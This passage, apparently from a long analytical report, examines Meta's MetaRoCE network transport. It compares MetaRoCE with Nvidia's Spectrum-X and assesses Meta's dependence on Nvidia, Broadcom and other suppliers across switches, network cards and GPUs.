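Meta and AMD compared MetaRoCE with standard RoCE on a cluster of 64 machines with AMD GPUs and network cards. They ran all-reduce and all-to-all operations using AMD's collective library. Like Nvidia in its comparison with plain ECMP, Meta used a baseline that it considers inadequate. The test does not show whether MetaRoCE would beat Spectrum-X.

Srinivasan and colleagues also report about 86% throughput when 1% of packets are lost. If each loss can waste 360 KB, as estimated earlier, a standard RoCE flow at 800 gigabits per second would use nearly half its bandwidth to resend data at that loss rate. The test is harsh, since 1% is hundreds of thousands of times the loss rate in OpenAI's job after it had stabilized.

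The evidence that MetaRoCE is used in production is weaker. In a post the day after Meta's, AMD (2026) wrote that the two companies implemented MetaRoCE on AMD's Pollara 400 card and then "deployed" it on the faster Vulcano 800. AMD also described the work as moving from proof of concept toward production, so "deployed" may mean only that the protocol runs on the card. The program for @Scale's August conference advertised real-world results from Meta's multiplane Flattened Planar Fabric and from long-distance links, but didn't include the number of GPUs involved.

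AMD's cards were a convenient starting point because their packet handling is programmable, so Meta and AMD could change the protocol in software and retest it without waiting for a new chip. They then moved the work to the 800-gigabit card without starting over.

### The specification and its rivals

Meta released the specification through the Open Compute Project, along with a reference implementation in software and a set of compliance tests. The tests matter because manufacturers can interpret the same specification differently. For instance, if one maker's card counted a resent packet as a new one on its path, another maker's card could misread the gap. Meta developed the tests with Keysight, a test equipment maker, to cover software, emulated hardware and finished chips.

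Meta had already helped start a broader effort, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which it announced with eight other companies in July 2023 (*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, 2025). The consortium's transport also sprays packets from the network card. The consortium released its first specification in June 2025, and version 1.1 has since added networks within a rack and programmable congestion control (Kerner, *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks*, 2026). Google's Falcon also handles loss and multiple paths in the network card, without PFC or adaptive routing, but Google built it for general data center traffic as well as AI.

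### What is left for Nvidia's switches to do

MetaRoCE needs only two features from a switch beyond basic forwarding. These are ECMP and explicit congestion notification (ECN), the marking of packets when queues build up. Most data center switches have both. Here is what that means for the main functions of a Spectrum switch:

| Switch function | Use with MetaRoCE |
|---|---|
| Fast forwarding and a large number of ports | Still essential |
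| ECMP and congestion marks | Required |
| Detailed traffic measurements | Optional, but useful for finding broken cables |
| Adaptive routing | Not required, and may interfere |
| Weights for distant failures | Largely unnecessary, since cards avoid bad paths |
| PFC | Not used |

ServerNews reports that spraying by the switch does not harm MetaRoCE, which is probably true in the sense that the data still ends up in the right place. But adaptive routing could send A2 and A3 from the earlier example through different spines. A3 might then arrive first, and the gap would no longer prove that A2 was lost. The path's delay estimate would also mix measurements from several routes. Unless MetaRoCE can allow for this, the two methods would interfere with each other, which gives Meta a good reason to turn off adaptive routing for MetaRoCE traffic.

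Dropping PFC might also make switches with smaller buffers, including Nvidia's, practical between buildings, because MetaRoCE traffic doesn't need the buffer space that Meta's backend aggregation switches reserve for PFC pauses. However, recovering from each packet loss would take much longer over 30 kilometers than inside a building, so Meta might keep the deep buffers anyway.

### Whether Nvidia's cards can run it

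MetaRoCE depends on the network card, and the cards known to run it are AMD's. When Nvidia announced support for MRC in May 2026, it said that customers could choose between its own transport, MRC and "other custom protocols" on ConnectX cards and Spectrum-X switches, and those other protocols could include MetaRoCE. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's MRC* (2026) reports that Gilad Shainer, an Nvidia senior vice president, spoke of further, undisclosed versions for particular large customers.

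One of those could have been MetaRoCE, which Meta had not yet announced, but neither statement mentions it. Shainer also expected large AI companies to keep tuning their own transports instead of settling on one standard. That gives Nvidia a commercial reason to support customers' protocols, since a customer that can't run its transport on ConnectX may buy another company's cards.

The reports that Meta is adopting Nvidia's latest cards along with Spectrum-6 are consistent with two arrangements. Meta may run Nvidia's own transport in its Vera Rubin clusters, which could then use nearly all of Spectrum-X, including adaptive routing, and keep MetaRoCE for machines with AMD cards. Or Nvidia may have put MetaRoCE on its cards, in which case Meta would use both the cards and the switches but replace the method that normally connects them. The first arrangement is more likely on current evidence,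 since Nvidia has described its own multiplane technique as part of the work with Meta. But according to the @Scale program, MetaRoCE makes the Flattened Planar Fabric possible, so the second becomes much more plausible if the Vera Rubin machines use that fabric.

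## Openness, supplier choice and dependence on Nvidia

Meta could stop buying Nvidia's switch chips without much trouble. Replacing Nvidia's network cards would be harder, and replacing its GPUs far harder, because Nvidia alone controls some layers of the system, while Meta or an industry body controls others.

### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Who controls it | What Meta would change to leave Nvidia |
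|---|---|---|
| Rack | Meta, following an Open Compute Project standard | Nothing |
| Switch hardware | Meta | The main board. For IceCube, Meta could simply order the Broadcom version |
| FBOSS | Meta, which publishes the code | Any code or settings specific to Spectrum chips |
| SAI | The Open Compute Project | Nothing, unless Meta relies on additions that only Nvidia supports |
| SAI library and development kit | The maker of the switch chip | Install Broadcom's or Cisco's and repeat the tests |
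| Switch chip | Nvidia | Buy switches with another chip |
| Path selection and congestion control | Nvidia, which has published the main ideas but not every rule | Use MetaRoCE, a scheduled fabric or another maker's adaptive routing |
| Network card | Nvidia | Buy other cards and possibly redesign the server |

Meta keeps its racks, FBOSS and SAI whichever chip it buys, so its engineers would configure, update and monitor the network in much the same way after changing suppliers.

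Meta also does without some of the software that Nvidia offers with Spectrum-X. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta and Oracle embrace Nvidia's Spectrum-X* (2025), this includes the network operating system Cumulus Linux and the monitoring tool NetQ. Meta uses FBOSS and its own monitors instead. To change suppliers, a company that ran its network with Cumulus Linux and NetQ would probably have to replace its tools and retrain its engineers as well as change its switches.

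SAI is open, but Meta still needs the chip maker's library to carry out its commands. Meta would have the same kind of dependence if it changed chips, because it would then have to wait for Broadcom or Cisco, rather than Nvidia, to fix bugs.

Nvidia's routing and congestion methods are only partly public. Khashab and colleagues explained how a card sets a limit for each plane, but not the exact rules for raising and lowering it. Another company could imitate the approach, but could not be sure that its cards would work well alongside Nvidia's. MetaRoCE has a public specification and compliance tests, which make it much easier to check whether different companies' cards work well together.

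The network cards are harder to replace than the switches, partly because a full-size four-plane fabric has about 43 cards for every switch. The cards at both ends of a connection also have to use the same transport protocol. Ordinary Ethernet switches can forward packets from any maker's cards, so Meta could in principle replace the switches one plane at a time.

If Meta left Nvidia, it would have little reason to remove working equipment. It would order something else for the next building and keep the Nvidia switches in older buildings until they wore out. Meta would mainly need time and engineering work to prepare a replacement. It has already done much of that work for IceCube by developing a Broadcom version, although this helps only if Broadcom has enough chips to sell when Meta wants them.

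### How Nvidia adds to Meta's choices

Nagarajan, Meta's vice president of networking engineering, said in October 2025 that Nvidia's technology would help Meta "extend our open networking approach", according to Computer Weekly. Meta's range of switches largely supports this. In the 51.2-terabit generation, Meta already had switches with Broadcom and Cisco chips, so the Minipack3N gave it a third supplier. In the 102.4-terabit generation, Meta has announced only Broadcom and Nvidia versions of IceCube, its newest switch, so without Nvidia, Broadcom would have been the only announced chip supplier.

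Meta depends on Broadcom, not Nvidia, for the switch chips in its scheduled fabric and between its buildings. The scheduled fabric relies on Broadcom's own cells and credits, so it ties Meta to its supplier more tightly than an ordinary Ethernet fabric with Spectrum chips does, even though Nvidia has the stronger reputation for lock-in.

Simon Leopold, an analyst at Raymond James, predicted in February that Meta would "continue to multisource", according to Fintool's *Meta Goes All-In on NVIDIA* (2026), an investor page written by an AI agent. The prediction has held up, as Meta agreed to buy AMD's AI chips a week later and introduced both versions of IceCube in October.

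Meta has also joined an effort to build an alternative to Nvidia's network inside the rack. In October, the switch maker Arista announced Ethernet-based rack designs with partners including Meta, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft. Cooney (2026), in *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric*, describes them as an alternative to proprietary connections such as NVLink. The scale-up design follows the Open Compute Project's ESUN effort. Kerravala (2026), in *Arista takes Ethernet into the rack, and the network becomes the backplane*, explains that it connects up to 144 accelerators through a single layer of switches and up to 1,024 across several racks. By comparison, Nvidia's NVLink groups at Meta have 72 GPUs each.

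The partnership shows that Meta is helping to create alternatives to Nvidia while buying from it, though it doesn't mean that Meta will buy Arista's racks. These alternatives would mainly benefit systems with AMD's accelerators or Meta's own, because the Nvidia GPUs that Meta buys connect to each other through NVLink.

### How dependence could still grow

Meta's list of Nvidia products keeps growing. The February agreement covered GPUs, CPUs and switches, and reports from October added the newest network cards. In its November results release, Nvidia said Meta also planned to expand its use of Vera Rubin machines, Vera CPUs, Spectrum-X and BlueField-4 (reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026). BlueField-4 is a processor that takes over networking, storage and security work from a server's CPU. Meta could replace any one of these products, but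 replacing several at once would mean testing many new combinations.

Some functions also need both Nvidia switches and Nvidia network cards. If Meta used Nvidia's own transport in a Vera Rubin cluster and then replaced the Spectrum switches with Broadcom ones, the cards could still divide traffic among the planes. But Nvidia designed the cards for switches that mark packets only after adaptive routing has run out of good paths. Meta's engineers would have to adjust the Broadcom switches to produce similar marks, and might not get the same performance. The replacement would be much simpler if the cluster ran MetaRoCE, which needs only ordinary multipath routing and congestion marks.

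Selling several products together could also let Nvidia undercut companies that sell only switches. Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU costs $40,000 and a switch costs $100,000. At 43 GPUs per switch, a customer spends $1.72 million on GPUs for every switch it buys. If Nvidia took 1% off the GPUs for customers who also bought its switches, those customers would save $17,200 per switch. A rival would have to cut its switch price by about 17% to match that.

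Nvidia and Meta have not disclosed their prices, so outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia offered Meta anything like this. According to Fintool, Arista's executives told investors in December 2025 that such bundling "definitely can work", but that more experienced network teams generally prefer to buy the parts separately. Arista has an obvious interest in that view, but few companies fit its description of an experienced network team better than Meta, which writes its own switch software and transport protocol.

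Nvidia is also opening some parts of its system in ways that could make customers more dependent on other parts. Its November release describes work with the chip designer MediaTek to let custom accelerators use Nvidia's racks through NVLink Fusion. A customer could then replace Nvidia's GPUs with its own chips but keep Nvidia's network inside the rack. This would give customers more choice, but Nvidia would still supply a part that would be hard to remove.

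A purchase that covers several generations also exposes Meta to changes at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, thinks the company has shown that it can run without Huang but has not shown who will decide its long-term direction. Nvidia has set its product plans through 2028, so any change would probably take time to reach customers. If a change affected the switches, Meta could order more Broadcom versions of IceCube. Moving training jobs to other accelerators would take longer, because Meta would have to adapt its software as well as its hardware.

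### Nvidia's reply to the lock-in charge

In July 2026, industry analysts Dave Vellante and Bob Laliberte asked Gilad Shainer, Nvidia's senior vice president for networking, about lock-in. Nvidia responds that Spectrum-X uses standard Ethernet protocols, supports RoCE and works with several network operating systems. The analysts gave their assessment in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's AI networking moat is real* (2026).

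Meta and OpenAI provide good evidence that the parts of Spectrum-X don't have to be used as a complete set. Meta runs Spectrum chips under FBOSS, which Nvidia did not write. OpenAI uses Nvidia's network cards with Broadcom's switches, and in some clusters the card selects the path instead of the Spectrum switch.

Vellante and Laliberte agreed that Nvidia's answer had substance but did not think it settled the matter. They argued that openness should be judged across the whole system, not just the Ethernet protocol. In their view, Nvidia's lead comes from how closely it has integrated its processors, NVLink, switches, network cards, software, racks and cooling. A customer may be free to connect another maker's switch but lose performance by doing so. Writing in the trade press, Hsiao put the criticism more strongly, saying that Nvidia was moving to "lock down the networking layer" of the largest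 AI data centers with Spectrum-6.

Nvidia's claim of openness is harder to accept because the company also sells its products by arguing that the whole system should be designed together. The more a customer gains from that approach, the more it loses by replacing one part. Shainer told Vellante and Laliberte that a company without a network engineered as part of its computers had built only a "server farm", not an AI factory. Computer Weekly reported that Joe DeLaere, another Nvidia manager, said in a media briefing before the October 2025 summit that networking, computing, mechanical design, power and cooling "must be designed as one".

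Meta complicates both sides of this debate because it supplies its own switch design and operating system, and in some clusters perhaps its own transport. If the critics are right that the advantage comes from using all of Nvidia's parts together, Meta gets less of it than a customer that buys everything, but would also lose less by changing suppliers. If Meta's clusters perform about as well as Nvidia's complete system, the parts must be more interchangeable than Nvidia suggests in its marketing. Meta could test this by running the same job on the two versions of IceCube, but it has not published such a comparison.

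Kerravala attributes Nvidia's advantage to the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips. Meta provides much of the system and software for its switches itself. It can't provide the supply chain, which may matter more when chips are scarce. Kress says Nvidia has supply agreements through the end of the decade, so even if Meta preferred Broadcom's chips, it might buy Spectrum chips because Nvidia can deliver them.

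### Nvidia's sales and its rivals

Nvidia's networking business brought in $8.19 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, or 16% of data center revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Networking revenue had grown 162% in a year, nearly three times as fast as computing revenue. Total data center revenue more than doubled over the next year, to $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported in November.

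Nvidia's networking revenue includes InfiniBand and NVLink as well as Ethernet, so these figures don't measure the success of Spectrum-X. A customer that buys a rack of 72 GPUs also buys the NVLink switches inside it, so networking revenue would rise with GPU sales even if nobody chose Nvidia's Ethernet over a competitor's.

Investors initially treated the February agreement as mildly bad news for Nvidia's rivals. Fintool reported that Arista and AMD shares each fell 2.5% after hours and Broadcom fell 0.8%, while Nvidia rose 1.9%. Moves this small are weak evidence of the long-term effect. AMD's shares fell just before Meta placed a large order with AMD.

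The reaction also fits poorly with how Meta uses Nvidia's switch chips. Nvidia supplies chips for switches that Meta designs, so it competes most directly with Broadcom, not with Arista, which sells finished switches. Meta may still buy fewer switches from Arista as it builds more of its own. Broadcom's smaller fall doesn't contradict the view that it is Nvidia's most direct competitor here, because Broadcom has many other businesses.

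Evercore ISI analyst Amit Daryanani thought news of the February deal was "more of a reiteration" of the October 2025 announcement and would not affect Arista's near-term forecast. His view of the networking part was sound, since Meta had already introduced the Minipack3N. Just before the deal, Arista expected $3.25 billion in revenue from AI networking in 2026, twice the 2025 figure. Its total quarterly revenue has since reached $3 billion for the first time, according to Network World. The deal evidently did not stop Arista's growth, though the company might have grown faster without it.

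Broadcom has kept a major role at Meta, but Meta has not announced a Cisco version of IceCube. Cisco has begun working more closely with Nvidia. According to the November release, it is helping to develop infrastructure for Vera Rubin and a new type of optical module, USFP, that would carry more data in the same space. Cisco competes with Nvidia in switch chips but also sells equipment for Nvidia's systems.

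### What each company gains

For Meta, the most obvious benefit of having more than one supplier is bargaining power. Nvidia's gross margin in its latest quarter was 74.8%, so it spent about $25 on making and delivering its products for every $100 of sales. That figure covers the whole company, and the margin on switches may be quite different. But margins that high give a customer a strong reason to keep another supplier ready. The Nvidia version of IceCube gives Meta similar leverage over Broadcom.

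Meta may have chosen Nvidia partly to put pressure on Broadcom, but this is only an inference. Nagarajan publicly cited openness, efficiency and the predictability needed to train larger models. Those reasons are compatible with a bargaining motive, which is plausible because the same switch is offered with chips from two makers.

Buying more of Nvidia's product set may also save Meta time. According to Kerravala, the largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin machines into production in about a month, half as long as Grace Blackwell had taken. A month saved on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would give Meta about 72 million more GPU-hours, which could easily be worth more than a discount on switches. However, Kerravala doesn't attribute the faster deployment to the network, and Meta's reliance on its own switch designs could reduce the time saved.

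Nvidia gains a switch-chip customer that was unlikely to buy its complete switches. It can also point to FBOSS when other customers worry about being tied to its software. Fintool also quoted Srini Pajjuri of RBC Capital Markets, who called the February agreement "clearly incremental" for Nvidia. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Daryanani's view, because Pajjuri was judging the whole deal, in which the processors were worth far more than the network.

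The companies' financial ties have also grown. In February, Meta expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, Fintool reported. By late October, Meta was trying to raise $95 billion, and Nvidia planned to buy $3 billion of Meta's shares (Udinmwen, *Nvidia’s new Vera Rubin chips are heading to Meta*, 2026). The two companies also agreed to make Meta's Muse models, which already run on Nvidia's equipment, perform better and cheaper to run (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia, Meta Deepen AI Ties With $3 Billion Investment Deal*, 2026).

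Nvidia's investment is about 3% of what Meta hoped to raise, too little to give Nvidia much influence over which switches Meta buys. AMD and Broadcom had also shown interest in the shares, according to TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia*. All three companies sell chips to Meta, so they may have wanted to help a large customer keep spending, or just considered the shares a good investment.
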